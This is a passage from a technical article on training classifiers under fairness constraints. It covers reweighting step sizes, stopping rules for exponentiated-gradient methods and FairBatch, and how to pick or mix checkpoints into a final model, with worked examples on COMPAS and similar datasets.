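The held-out part influences the network only through a few multipliers, so the network is much less likely to overfit it. Cotter and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between constraint violations on held-out and new data. The bound depends on the number of constraints and held-out examples, but not on the size of the network. It is loose, at least 0.08 with four constraints, 2,055 held-out examples, 95% confidence and an optimization accuracy of 0.05. The proofs require either an ideal optimizer or strongly convex losses, so for neural networks the method is a heuristic.

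They compared it with a version that used all the training data for both purposes, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Each cell gives the test error and the largest test violation, which is the most by which any rate exceeds its permitted limit. A negative violation means that every rate is below its limit.

| Data and model | No constraint | Same data for both | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
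| Communities, linear | .142, .300 | .173, .022 | .199, −.008 |
| Business listings, lookup-table model | .156, .278 | .222, .073 | .221, .072 |
| Adult, neural network | .156, .075 | .156, .011 | .169, .005 |
| COMPAS, neural network | .353, .046 | .353, .038 | .378, .004 |

The COMPAS network illustrates the equal-opportunity failure. Without constraints, its training violation was only .004, so there was almost nothing to correct. The version with shared data ended with nearly the same test violation as ordinary training. With separate data, the disparity was visible and the violation was almost eliminated, but the error rose by 2.5 points, perhaps partly because the network trained on half as many examples. On the business listings, separate data brought no clear benefit.

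Cherepanova and colleagues report an apparently contradictory result. When they computed their penalties on held-out X-rays, the average test gap rose from .047 to between .054 and .091. But they used those penalties to train the network itself, whose millions of parameters could overfit them directly. In Cotter and colleagues' method, only the multipliers are adjusted using the held-out data. The size of the X-ray result is also uncertain because the test set was small.

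Measuring the gap in true positive rates on held-out data does not by itself make the weights effective. If a network fits its training data perfectly, a persistent held-out gap will keep changing the multipliers, but the network will hardly change. A large network therefore needs held-out measurements together with early stopping, weight decay or some other limit on its fit.

### The cost to a small group

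Splitting the data leaves few examples of a small group for either training or measurement. In the 1,000-person dataset, an even split leaves 50 of B's positives for each. If the true positive rate is about 0.7 in both groups, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.075, so a real gap of 0.10 is hard to distinguish from zero. Holding out only a fifth of the data leaves more for training but raises the standard error to 0.12. Reducing the standard error of B's rate alone to 0.01, roughly what a tolerance of 0.02 would require, takes 2,100 held-out positives from B. In Waterbirds, half of the smallest group is 28 images, so one image changes the group's measured accuracy by 3.6 points.

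If a method retrains the network in each round, cross-validation lets it use every example for both training and measurement. With the data split into five parts, each round trains five networks, measures each on the part left out of its training, and pools the results. Each example helps train four of the five networks, so a round takes about four times the training work of a single network on all the data. The data used to choose the final model must stay separate from the five parts.

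The split should also keep related examples, such as multiple records of the same person, in the same part. Cherepanova and colleagues trained face-recognition networks and validated them on other photographs of the people in the training data. One intervention reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 points on those photographs but increased it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of new people.

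### Changing margins instead of weights

That intervention changed the margin, the lead that the correct answer must have over its competitors, and demanded a larger one for women. FIFA, the method of Deng and colleagues, uses the same idea for equalized odds. During training it subtracts a number $\Delta_{y,a}$ from the score of the correct label $y$ for members of group $a$:

$$\Delta_{y,a}=\frac{C}{\tilde n_y^{1/4}}+\delta_{y,a}$$

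Here $\tilde n_y$ is the number of examples with that label, adjusted for the sizes of the groups within it, and $C$ and $\delta_{y,a}$ are tunable settings. Rarer labels and smaller groups get larger margins, which moves the boundary away from them and leaves more room for new examples that differ slightly from the training data.

Deng and colleagues combined these margins with a simpler version of Agarwal and colleagues' method that tries a fixed grid of multipliers. With ResNet-18 on CelebA and a tolerance of 0.01, the test violation fell from 20.29% to 2.75%. Training violations were similar, at 6.69% and 5.31%, so nearly all of the improvement came from fairness carrying over better to new data. With logistic regression on the Dutch census records, the violation fell only from 4.43% to 4.35%.

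The CelebA figures are probably too favorable to FIFA, because Deng and colleagues chose the best settings by their loss on the test set and FIFA had more settings to search. They reran the selected settings 20 times and still found a clear advantage, but establishing its size would require a fresh test set.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the margins alone explain such a large improvement. In the two-point example, subtracting $\Delta$ from the log-odds changes the loss from $e^{-m}$ to $e^{-(m-\Delta)}=e^{\Delta}e^{-m}$, which is the same as applying a weight of $e^{\Delta}$. The effect of an added margin should therefore fade with long training, as the effect of a weight does. Deng and colleagues searched values of $C$ and $\delta$ only up to 0.01, which is equivalent to a weight of at most about 1.02 unless the code rescales the scores.

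Zhai and colleagues note that the effect of multiplicative adjustments does not fade. If the loss halves the positive example's log-odds, the boundary in the two-point example settles at $-1/3$ however steep the model becomes. For linear classifiers, weights also influence the final boundary if cross-entropy is replaced with a loss that declines more slowly for confident predictions. Neither change is supported by direct evidence on fairness like that which Deng and colleagues provide for FIFA, and the face-recognition result shows that larger margins can fail on new people.

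### Signs that the weights have stopped working

The most direct warning that the weights have lost their effect is a difference between training and validation disparity. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, disparity is zero on the training data but persists on the validation data. For demographic parity, each group's positive rate on the training data equals its share of positive labels, and changing the weights does not move it. Logging training accuracy for every combination of group and label makes both cases easy to recognize, because every value will be at or near 100%.

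The other warning sign is a multiplier that keeps rising. In the earlier retraining example, B's multiplier rose by less in each round as the gap closed. With a perfect fit, it rises by 0.150 every round, and after 37 rounds the weight ratio passes 256, the most extreme ratio that Byrd and Lipton tested. A multiplier that oscillates around a fixed value has a different cause, usually a large step size or a noisy measurement.

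If the logs are ambiguous, a small experiment can show whether the weights are affecting the network. It involves training two networks with the same weights and different random seeds, and a third with a weight ratio ten times as large. If the third differs from the first two on validation data no more than they differ from each other, the weights are not affecting the network, and further rounds of reweighting will not help until something limits how closely it fits the training data.

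## Deciding how many rounds to run

The number of rounds a procedure needs depends on its step size. Small steps take many rounds to close the gap, and large ones overshoot it, so it makes sense to choose the two settings together.

### Step size in the example of 1,000 people

With a step size of 1, Jiang and Nachum's rule reduced the gap in positive rates from 0.250 to 0.117 in three rounds. A short calculation predicts the later rounds. The weights multiply a group's odds of a positive label by $e^{\lambda}$. If the model's positive rate $r$ matches that of the weighted labels, as the example assumes, the slope of $r$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $r(1-r)$.

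Let $g$ be the gap between the two groups' rates. Group A makes up 60% of the data, so its rate lies $0.4g$ above the overall rate and B's lies $0.6g$ below it. One update therefore lowers A's multiplier by $0.4\eta g$ and raises B's by $0.6\eta g$. Near balance, both rates are close to 0.392 and both slopes are close to $0.392\times0.608=0.238$. A's rate falls by $0.238\times0.4\eta g$ and B's rises by $0.238\times0.6\eta g$, so the gap changes to

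$$g_{\text{next}}\approx\big(1-\eta\,r(1-r)\big)\,g$$

With $\eta=1$, each round multiplies the gap by about 0.76. A step size of $\eta=1/0.238\approx4.2$ would close the gap in a single round. Above $2/0.238\approx8.4$, the factor is below −1, so each round reverses the gap's sign and makes it larger. The table uses the exact weights instead of this approximation. A negative gap means that B has the higher rate.

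| Step size $\eta$ | Gap after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Rounds to get under 0.02 | Rounds to get under 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .245, .239, .234 | about 110 | about 140 |
| 1 | .196, .152, .117 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | .140, .075, .040 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | .023, .001, .000 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | −.215, .190, −.167 | 24 | 31 |
| 9 | −.273, .294, −.316 | never | never |

A step of 8 takes more rounds than a step of 1 because the gap keeps jumping from one side of zero to the other. With a step of 9, the gap grows until it reaches the limit set by the rates, which must stay between 0 and 1.

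The best step size depends on the data. If only 5% of predictions are positive, the slope is 0.0475 and a step of 1 multiplies the gap by 0.95. Reducing the gap tenfold then takes 48 rounds, compared with 9 in the example.

The number of rounds needed also depends on the model. If a threshold turns scores into predictions, $\lambda$ changes only the predictions of people near the threshold. Suppose 10% of each group have scores between 0.38 and 0.62, a range of about one unit in log-odds. If the weights shift everyone's log-odds by $\lambda$, the slope is about 0.1, so the step size that closes the gap in one round is about 10 instead of 4.2. A very confident network has few scores in that range, so its predictions may hardly change for many rounds.

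### One hundred rounds for every dataset

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum used $\eta=1$ and 100 rounds on all their data, with no test for stopping earlier. Each run trained 101 models, including the initial one. They kept the same settings for the MNIST network, which they trained for 10,000 batches each time.

For most of Jiang and Nachum's datasets, 100 rounds was probably more than enough. At a positive rate of 0.24, roughly that of Adult, the slope is 0.18, and 23 rounds would reduce the gap a hundredfold if the model responded as in the example. Too few rounds is therefore an unlikely explanation for the violations that remained on their test data, such as .0774 for equal opportunity on COMPAS. But they publish no curve of violation against rounds, so this cannot be checked directly.

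The same settings would fail on data with very rare positives. At a positive rate of 1%, each round with $\eta=1$ would multiply the gap by 0.99, leaving 37% of it after 100 rounds. Someone who used these settings for a fraud detector could wrongly conclude that reweighting does not work.

### Stopping when neither player can gain much

Agarwal and colleagues stop when their game between the model and the multipliers is close to equilibrium. After each round they average the models trained so far, which gives a randomized classifier, and they also average the multipliers. They then ask two questions:

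- How much lower could the objective $L$ go if the first player trained a new model against the average multipliers?
- How much higher could it go if the second player put the whole budget $R$ on the constraint that the average classifier violates most?

The stopping gap $\nu_t$ is the larger of the two amounts, and the procedure ends when $\nu_t$ is at most a chosen threshold $\nu$. Answering the first question requires an extra training run in every round.

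At that point, the classifier's error on the training data is within $2\nu$ of the lowest possible error under the constraints, and no constraint exceeds its tolerance by more than $(1+2\nu)/R$. On new data, both bounds include an additional term for statistical error.

Agarwal and colleagues also limit how long this can take. With $K$ inequalities and a largest possible violation of $\rho$, they prove that after $t$ rounds

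$$\nu_t\le\frac{R\ln(K+1)}{\eta\,t}+\eta\,\rho^2R$$

The first term shrinks as the rounds continue. The second depends on the step size and never shrinks, so a step that is too large may prevent the procedure from ever reaching $\nu$. They choose $\eta=\nu/(2\rho^2R)$, which makes the second term $\nu/2$, and then count the rounds until the first term has also fallen to $\nu/2$. Demographic parity with $m$ groups has $2m$ inequalities and $\rho$ is at most 2, so the procedure stops within

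$$\frac{16\,R^2\ln(2m+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. Halving $\nu$ halves the step size and quadruples the number of rounds.

For two groups, $R=1$ and $\nu=0.05$, the limit is $16\times1.609/0.0025$, or about 10,300 rounds, with a step size of 0.00625. Even that many rounds give no useful fairness guarantee, because with $R=1$ the bound on the violation is 1.1, which is larger than any possible difference between rates. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.02 requires $R=55$, which raises the limit to 31 million rounds.

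The limit is high partly because $\rho=2$ is too cautious. In the example of 1,000 people, no classifier can put a group's rate more than 0.6 away from the overall rate, so with a tolerance of 0.02, $\rho$ is 0.62. This lowers the limit for $R=1$ from 10,300 to about 990. The larger problem is that a useful fairness guarantee requires a large budget, and the limit grows with the square of the budget. If the budget and $\nu$ are set so that optimization error is no larger than statistical error, the limit grows with the square of the number of examples for most kinds of model.

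In practice the procedure needs far fewer rounds than this limit, which is useful for showing how the settings depend on each other but not for planning a run. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many rounds their experiments took, but a worked example, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, records 29 calls to the training algorithm with the maximum set to 50 rounds. Those calls include extra training runs for the stopping test, so there were fewer than 29 rounds.

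### Defaults in software libraries

The Python library Fairlearn implements this method with a default maximum of 50 rounds. IBM's fairness toolkit AIF360 uses the same defaults.

An older version of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* sets the budget to 100, the step size to 2 divided by the budget (0.02), and $\nu$ to a multiple of the standard error of the first model's error rate. With 1,000 examples and an error rate of 0.15, that standard error is 0.011. The theoretical limit for $\nu=0.011$ is about two billion rounds.

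The code uses two methods to speed up convergence. It reduces the step size when the stopping gap has not fallen enough since an earlier check. After each round, it also searches for the best mixture of all the models trained so far, which can come much closer to equilibrium than weighting them equally.

A run that ends at round 50 may not have converged. Fairlearn records the smallest stopping gap in `best_gap_`. According to its documentation, the violation is guaranteed to be at most twice the sum of `eps` and that gap. With `eps` at its default of 0.01 and a gap of 0.03, the bound is 0.08, four times a tolerance of 0.02. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, so for them the gap is more useful as a warning that the run ended too early than as proof of fairness.

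The setting `eps` is easy to misread because its meaning changed in version 0.5.0. In the older code, it sets the tolerance and also determines the budget. Now it determines only the budget, and users have to set the tolerance in the constraint itself. The library is still changing (piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists a June 2026 release, version 0.14.0), so users should check the defaults in their installed version.

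### Why the budget and the step size depend on each other

Wu and Hunt (2022), in *Bias Mitigating Machine Learning Training System*, a patent from the software company SAS, ran the method of Agarwal and colleagues on Adult and plotted each group's average prediction by round. With too small a budget, the gap between men and women hardly changed. With too large a budget, the gap switched sign from round to round and did not close. A budget that worked for one step size caused the same oscillation when they increased the step size.

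The worked example shows why. The multipliers start equal, and the first update changes the loss for approving someone by an amount that depends almost entirely on the product $R\eta$. Fairlearn's default keeps this product at 2 for any $R$. With violations of +0.10 for A and −0.15 for B, the update lowers the loss for approving a member of B by 0.26 and raises it for a member of A by 0.17. The next model approves members of B whose estimated probability of a positive label is above 0.37 and members of A above 0.59, instead of 0.50 for both.

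If the budget stays at 100 but the step size is 1, the product is 100. The discount for B is then far larger than the penalty for an error, so the next model approves everyone in B and nobody in A. With a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.02, the discount is 0.0026 and almost no predictions change.

Wu and Hunt's system keeps the step size fixed and searches for a suitable budget by training for a few rounds at a time. It raises the budget if the violations have barely moved from their starting values and lowers it if they change too much from one round to the next. When neither problem remains, it trains the final model with that budget. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, a guide to the method, likewise lists slow convergence and sensitivity to the learning rate and tolerance among its limitations.

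### Fixed steps in FairBatch

FairBatch's fixed step size $\alpha$ makes its convergence easy to describe. If $\lambda^*$ is the share with the smallest disparity, Roh and colleagues prove that after $t$ updates

$$|\lambda^{(t)}-\lambda^*|\le\max\big\{|\lambda^{(0)}-\lambda^*|-t\alpha,\ \alpha\big\}$$

The distance shrinks by $\alpha$ per update until it is within $\alpha$, and it need not shrink any further. In the example, B's positives start with a share of 0.10. Suppose the best share is 0.20, which corresponds to a weight of 2:

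| Step size $\alpha$ | Updates needed | Range of the share afterwards | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 999 | .1999 to .2001 | 1.999 to 2.001 |
| 0.01 | 9 | .19 to .21 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | .15 to .25 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The proof assumes a single constraint, such as equal opportunity, and a model that is fully trained for each share. In a real run, a network may take ten epochs to respond to a change, and the share can then overshoot its target by about ten steps before the measured disparity changes sign.

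A run also has to be long enough for the share to reach its target. With one update per epoch, the share can move by at most $T\alpha$ in $T$ epochs. Three epochs of fine-tuning with $\alpha=0.01$ move it by at most 0.03, less than a third of the distance in the example. Roh and colleagues note that FairBatch can also update after a set number of batches, which allows more updates in a short run.

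The number of epochs that worked for one dataset or fairness definition is a poor guide to another. With logistic regression and equal opportunity, FairBatch ran for 300 epochs on the synthetic data, 100 on COMPAS and 400 on AdultCensus. For demographic parity, it ran for 450, 300 and 600 respectively. The fine-tuned image networks needed between 8 and 30.

### What additional rounds do

Early rounds lower the violation. Roh and colleagues plot disparity against epochs for several methods on their synthetic data, and FairBatch is among the fastest to reach low disparity. Later rounds bring smaller gains, and three things can make them useless or harmful.

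The first is sampling error. In the example, the gap is 0.018 after ten rounds with $\eta=1$, and 11 more rounds would take it below 0.001. But a gap between positive rates measured on 600 people in one group and 400 in the other has a standard error of about 0.03. The extra rounds would more than double the training time to remove a gap too small to distinguish from zero in the wider population. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that $\nu$ needs to be only as small as the statistical error.

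If a procedure measures disparity on the same people in every round, the sampling error does not average out. Suppose the measurement happens to understate the gap by 0.03. The rounds will then bring the measured gap to zero and leave a true gap of 0.03, however long they continue.

The second is noise that changes from round to round, for example because each measurement uses a new sample. Let $x=\eta\,r(1-r)$ be the fraction of the gap that one round removes. If the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap eventually fluctuates around zero with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{x/(2-x)}$. For $\sigma=0.02$, this is 0.007 with a step size of 1 and 0.019 with a step size of 4. The larger step closes the gap almost at once, but the remaining fluctuations are nearly as large as the measurement errors. A sensible compromise is to start with a large step and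 reduce it once the gap is small.

The third is lost accuracy. Roh and colleagues tried a version of FairBatch that changes the sampling share only while the disparity is above a threshold. On the synthetic data, a lower threshold reduced disparity but also accuracy. The threshold keeps the share from moving back and forth when the disparity is negligible.

The loss of accuracy can be large. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), which extends the method to problems with more than two labels, reports fairness improvements of up to 92% and accuracy losses of up to 14% across ten datasets. These are extremes and may not come from the same run, but the possible loss is a reason to set a minimum accuracy before starting.

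None of this evidence includes round-by-round measurements of test disparity in a neural network. Roh and colleagues' curves are for logistic regression, which has little capacity to overfit. In a large network, disparity may reach its minimum much earlier on held-out data than on training data, so the number of rounds should be based on held-out measurements.

### Choosing the settings for a new run

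The following procedure applies to a retraining scheme that uses Jiang and Nachum's rule. Its numerical thresholds are rules of thumb based on the worked example, not results from experiments.

1. Set the tolerance and a minimum accuracy. A tolerance well below the standard error of the held-out gap only adds rounds. A tolerance of zero can also cause trouble: when Jiang and Nachum trained their penalty baseline without any slack, it often converged to degenerate solutions, and they had to loosen the constraint in increments of 5%.
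2. Train the unweighted model with two or three random seeds. The spread of their gaps shows how much of any later change could be chance.
3. Run one trial round with a small step size $\eta_0$. If the gap goes from $g_0$ to $g_1$, the slope is roughly $s=(g_0-g_1)/(\eta_0g_0)$. If the change is no larger than the spread between seeds, repeat the trial with a larger step.
4. Set the step size to about $1/(2s)$, which should halve the gap in each round and leaves a wide margin before divergence. In the example, the trial round with $\eta_0=1$ gives $s=(0.250-0.196)/0.250=0.22$ and a step size of 2.3. Three more rounds then bring the gap just below 0.02, for a total of four instead of ten.
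5. Halve the step size if the gap changes sign in two consecutive rounds. If the gap keeps its sign but shrinks by less than a tenth per round, double the step size, provided the network is still responding to its weights.
6. Stop when the held-out gap has stayed within the tolerance for two rounds, when accuracy falls below the minimum, or when the gap has not reached a new low for several rounds. At a factor of 0.76 per round, five rounds should remove three quarters of the gap, so five without a new low are strong evidence that progress has ended. At a factor of 0.95, the same reduction takes 27 rounds, and stopping after five would be premature.
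7. Limit the total to two or three times the expected number of rounds, which is $\ln(g_0/\text{tolerance})$ divided by $-\ln|1-\eta s|$. For $g_0=0.25$, a tolerance of 0.02 and a factor of 0.76, the expected number is 10 and the limit is between 20 and 30.

A run that reaches the limit without meeting the tolerance needs to be diagnosed before it gets more rounds. The step size may be wrong, two constraints may be pulling the weights in opposite directions, or the multipliers may be growing without effect because the network fits its training data perfectly.

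For FairBatch, the trial has to measure how many epochs the network takes to respond to a new sampling share. The step should be small enough that the share changes only slightly in that time, and the run should be long enough for $T\alpha$ to cover the likely distance to the best share. If both conditions can't be met, as may happen in a short fine-tuning run, updating the share several times per epoch will help only if the network responds within a fraction of an epoch. If the network responds more slowly, the run has to be longer, or a retraining scheme may be the better choice.

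## Choosing the final model among the rounds

A run of 30 rounds can leave 30 checkpoints, and a search over settings multiplies that number. Someone has to turn them into one classifier, and there are four usual ways to do it:

- keep the last model
- keep the best checkpoint under a stated rule, such as the highest validation accuracy
- average the parameters or the scores of several checkpoints
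- keep several checkpoints and draw one at random for each prediction, which gives a randomized classifier

Keeping the last model is simplest, and it works if the disparity shrinks steadily, as in the retraining example with a step size of 1. With a neural network, the disparity may swing back and forth, so the last model may have a larger disparity than an earlier one.

### Why training may never settle

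Suppose that training can reach only two networks. Network P has an error rate of 0.20, and its true positive rate is 0.10 higher in group A than in group B. Network Q has an error rate of 0.21 and a gap of the same size in B's favor. With one multiplier $\lambda$ on the signed gap, training minimizes the error plus $\lambda$ times the gap:

$$L_P=0.20+0.10\,\lambda,\qquad L_Q=0.21-0.10\,\lambda$$

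When $\lambda$ is below 0.05, P has the lower value, so training produces P. Its gap favors A, which raises $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.05, training produces Q, whose gap lowers $\lambda$ again. At exactly 0.05 the two networks have the same value, but either one moves $\lambda$ away. So no pair of model and multiplier is stable, and the last model has a gap of 0.10 in one direction or the other.

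Using each network half the time gives an average gap of zero and an error of 0.205. This mixture is stable because a zero gap leaves the multiplier at 0.05, where the two networks score equally well. With convex losses and constraints, a single stable model exists under mild conditions, roughly because the models between P and Q are also available, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

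A step size that is too large also makes the gap change sign from round to round. Reducing the step size distinguishes the two causes, because the swings shrink if the step was too large. In the example with P and Q, smaller steps only make the run stay with each network for more rounds before it switches, and the gap still jumps between 0.10 and −0.10.

### Last, best and randomized classifiers on COMPAS

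Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, observed such swings in a two-layer network with 201 hidden units. They trained it on 70% of 6,172 COMPAS records, under the constraint that true positive rates be equal for Black and white defendants. The positive label is reoffending, so a higher true positive rate does not benefit a group. During training, the network violated first one side of the constraint and then the other.

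The comparison is between an unconstrained network and four classifiers from the constrained run: the last model, the checkpoint with the smallest loss, a uniform random draw from all saved checkpoints, and a random draw from two checkpoints with chosen probabilities. All figures are percentages, and the gap is the Black rate minus the white rate.

| Final classifier | Training accuracy | Training rates (Black, white) | Training gap | Test accuracy | Test rates (Black, white) | Test gap |
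|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 74.4 | 59.1, 39.6 | 19.5 | 65.6 | 50.0, 28.9 | 21.1 |
| Last model | 75.1 | 71.7, 46.0 | 25.7 | 67.2 | 66.1, 36.8 | 29.3 |
| Smallest loss | 76.0 | 61.5, 53.7 | 7.8 | 66.7 | 55.3, 40.2 | 15.1 |
| All checkpoints | 72.3 | 49.9, 52.0 | −2.1 | 63.4 | 46.3, 41.0 | 5.3 |
| Two checkpoints | 75.2 | 55.6, 55.4 | 0.2 | 66.0 | 48.8, 41.4 | 7.4 |

The last model had a larger gap than the network trained without a constraint. The mixture of two checkpoints met the constraint almost exactly on the training data and was no less accurate than the unconstrained network. It did not meet the constraint on the test data, where a gap of 7.4 points remained.

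The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 510 Black and 239 white reoffenders, so each test gap has a standard error of about 4 points. The last model is clearly worse than either mixture. The difference between the two mixtures is too small to interpret, and the advantage of the two-checkpoint mixture over the smallest-loss model is less certain than it appears from the table.

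Chen and colleagues also did not try the checkpoint with the gap closest to zero, an obvious alternative because choosing by smallest loss ignores fairness. The gap averaged −2.1 over all checkpoints but was 25.7 at the last one, so it must have been negative at others, and some checkpoint near a change of sign may have had a gap close to zero. The experiment is good evidence against automatically keeping the last model, but weaker evidence that no single checkpoint would have been acceptable.

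Chen and colleagues also prove that a model drawn uniformly from all iterations approaches the best error and approximately satisfies the constraints, if the network is wide enough and trained for long enough. Their bound on the constraint violation includes the terms $D^2/\kappa$ and $D^{5/2}/m^{1/4}$, where $D$ limits how far the parameters can move, $\kappa$ caps the multipliers and $m$ is the width. The experiment used $D=10$, $\kappa=1$ and $m=201$, which makes these terms 100 and 84 before constants. Two rates can differ by at most 1, so the theorem does not explain the result on COMPAS. Halving the second term would require a network 16 times as wide.

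### How few checkpoints a mixture needs

A uniform draw from all checkpoints requires storing them all, including poor ones from early in the run. Cotter and colleagues showed in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) that with $m$ constraints, a mixture of at most $m+1$ checkpoints is at least as good as the uniform draw. Their longer paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), describes the same procedure for shrinking the mixture.

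Let $\text{err}_t$ be the error of checkpoint $t$ and $g_{j,t}$ its violation of constraint $j$. The procedure looks for the probabilities $p_t$ that solve

$$\min_p\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,\text{err}_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,g_{j,t}\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t=1,\qquad p_t\ge 0$$

This is a linear program, and if it has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region. With $T$ unknowns, at least $T$ of the conditions hold with equality at a corner. Only $m+1$ of the conditions are not of the form $p_t\ge0$, so at least $T-m-1$ of the probabilities must be zero there. Solving the program requires only a table of each checkpoint's error and violations, with no further training.

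Often even fewer checkpoints are enough. Equal opportunity with two groups has two inequalities, one for each direction of the gap. With a positive tolerance, the gap cannot be at both limits at once, so two checkpoints are enough. Chen and colleagues also ended up with two. By the same reasoning, three are enough for equalized odds with two groups.

The result does not extend to the third option, averaging. Suppose one checkpoint gives all of B's positives a score of 0.45 and another gives them all 0.60. Choosing between the two checkpoints with equal probability approves half of these people on average, but averaging the scores gives everyone 0.525 and approves them all. Averaging parameters is even less predictable. Two networks with the same hidden units in a different order make identical predictions, but their average may behave quite differently. Neighboring checkpoints from one run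 are more alike, so averaging them may work, but the result is a new model whose disparity must be measured separately.

### Two identical applicants, two answers

A randomized classifier can approve one applicant and reject another with an identical file. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. A rejected applicant might also reapply, hoping to be assessed by the other model.

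The objection applies only to people for whom the models give different answers. If two checkpoints differ on 8% of applicants, chance decides the outcome for those applicants. The objection is serious for them, and there are several replies, some stronger than others.

Agarwal and colleagues defend randomization because it allows better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only deterministic classifiers with demographic parity give everyone the same prediction and are wrong half of the time, while a randomized one has an expected error of 3/8. These numbers arise, for example, if groups A and B are equally large, all members of A have identical features and half have positive labels, and B consists of two equally common types with 75% and 25% positives. A deterministic classifier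 must approve all of A or none of it, so parity requires it to do the same in B. A randomized classifier can achieve parity by approving each member of A with probability 1/2 and only the 75% type in B. Its expected error is then 1/2 in A and 1/4 in B, which averages to 3/8.

The gain in this example depends on A's members being indistinguishable. A network with many features can usually tell applicants apart and approve half of a group without randomizing, so the gain is probably smaller in practice.

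A single model also treats nearly identical people differently, since it rejects a score of 0.499 and approves 0.501. In an equal mixture of two models with different boundaries, crossing one boundary changes the probability of approval by 0.5 instead of 1. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) adds that applicants gain less from manipulating their features if similar people always have similar chances of approval. A mixture of two checkpoints has this property only weakly, because its approval probabilities can only be 0, 1 or one of the two mixing weights.

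The draw can also depend on the applicant's data, so that identical applicants always get the same answer and reapplying with the same data has no benefit. However, *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* reports that an earlier construction of this kind typically gave similar people very different predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that a single model is sometimes preferable, even if it is less accurate or modestly violates the fairness constraint. They find one by grid search, training a model for each of a range of multiplier values and keeping the one with the best trade-off. For demographic parity with two groups, the grid has only one dimension, because the adjustment for one group determines the other's. In the dataset of 1,000 people, B's adjustment is always −1.5 times A's. Equalized odds with two groups needs two dimensions. With four groups, demographic parity needs three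 dimensions and equalized odds needs six, which they consider too computationally demanding. In their experiments, which used no neural networks, the grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on training data but came very close to the randomized classifier on test data.

A single checkpoint is the easier choice when someone has to justify individual decisions. A lender that uses a mixture of checkpoints needs to log which one produced each decision.

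### Rules for picking one checkpoint

Maheshwari and Perrot selected models for FairGrad and for every method they compared it with as follows:

1. Train for 50 epochs with each of the $X$ combinations of settings.
2. Keep the models from the last five epochs of each run, which gives $5X$ candidates.
3. Find the highest validation accuracy among them, $\alpha^*$.
4. Among the candidates with a validation accuracy of at least $\alpha^*-0.03$, choose the one with the lowest validation disparity.

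The accuracy limit excludes useless models only if the labels are reasonably balanced. If 2% of labels are positive, a model that rejects everyone has an accuracy of 0.98, which is within 0.03 of any possible maximum. Its disparity is zero, so the rule would choose it. Replacing accuracy with the average of the true positive and true negative rates avoids this, because the useless model then scores 0.5.

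Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, use two other rules. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which process images and text together.) For ordinary training, they take each group's best accuracy over all candidates as an ideal point and choose the candidate closest to it:

$$\min_t\ \sqrt{\sum_a\big(\text{acc}_{a,t}-\max_s \text{acc}_{a,s}\big)^2}$$

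The chosen model then serves as the baseline for judging fairness methods. Their second rule, fairness without harm, sorts a method's candidates by how they compare with this baseline and takes the first category that is not empty:

- If any candidates are better for both groups, choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap.
- Otherwise, look at candidates that help the worse-off group and hurt the better-off one, and again choose the smallest gap.
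- Otherwise, look at candidates that are worse for both groups, and choose the one closest to the baseline.

The rule never considers candidates that help the better-off group and hurt the other.

The following invented validation results illustrate how much the choice of rule matters. Group A makes up 60% of the data, and a positive gap means A has the higher true positive rate.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy | True positive rate gap | Distance to ideal point |
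|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .90 | .80 | .860 | +.12 | .040 |
| 2 | .87 | .83 | .854 | +.06 | .032 |
| 3 | .85 | .84 | .846 | +.04 | .050 |
| 4 | .84 | .83 | .836 | −.02 | .061 |
| 5 (last) | .80 | .82 | .808 | +.01 | .102 |

Under FairGrad's rule, accuracy must be at least .830, which excludes checkpoint 5. Of the remaining checkpoints, checkpoint 4 has the smallest gap. Checkpoint 2 is closest to the ideal point of .90 for A and .84 for B. Choosing by overall accuracy alone would keep checkpoint 1.

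The fairness-without-harm rule can also choose checkpoint 1. If the baseline had accuracies of .88 and .79, only checkpoint 1 would be more accurate for both groups, so the rule would choose it even though it has the largest gap in true positive rates. Its accuracy gap, .10, would also exceed the baseline's .09. Both of Tan and colleagues' rules use accuracy, so anyone who wants equal opportunity has to replace it with each group's true positive rate.

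With a tolerance of .02, the linear program assigns checkpoints 2 and 4 a probability of one half each. The mixture has an average gap of .02 and an accuracy of .845, about one percentage point higher than the .836 for checkpoint 4 alone. The lender has to decide whether that gain justifies randomizing despite the objections.

### How the rule changes the ranking of methods

Tan and colleagues compared selection rules on seven image datasets for three methods: ordinary training, RandAugment (which randomly alters the training images) and group DRO, the reweighting method of Sagawa and colleagues. Each cell gives the test gap between the two groups in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The gap is in accuracy, except for the skin-disease datasets HAM10000 and Fitz17k, where it is in the area under the ROC curve. The first number in each cell is for the model with the best overall performance.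 The second is for the model closest to the ideal point in the ordinary training column, and for the model chosen by fairness without harm in the other two columns.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | RandAugment | Group DRO | Smallest gap, first rule | Smallest gap, second rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
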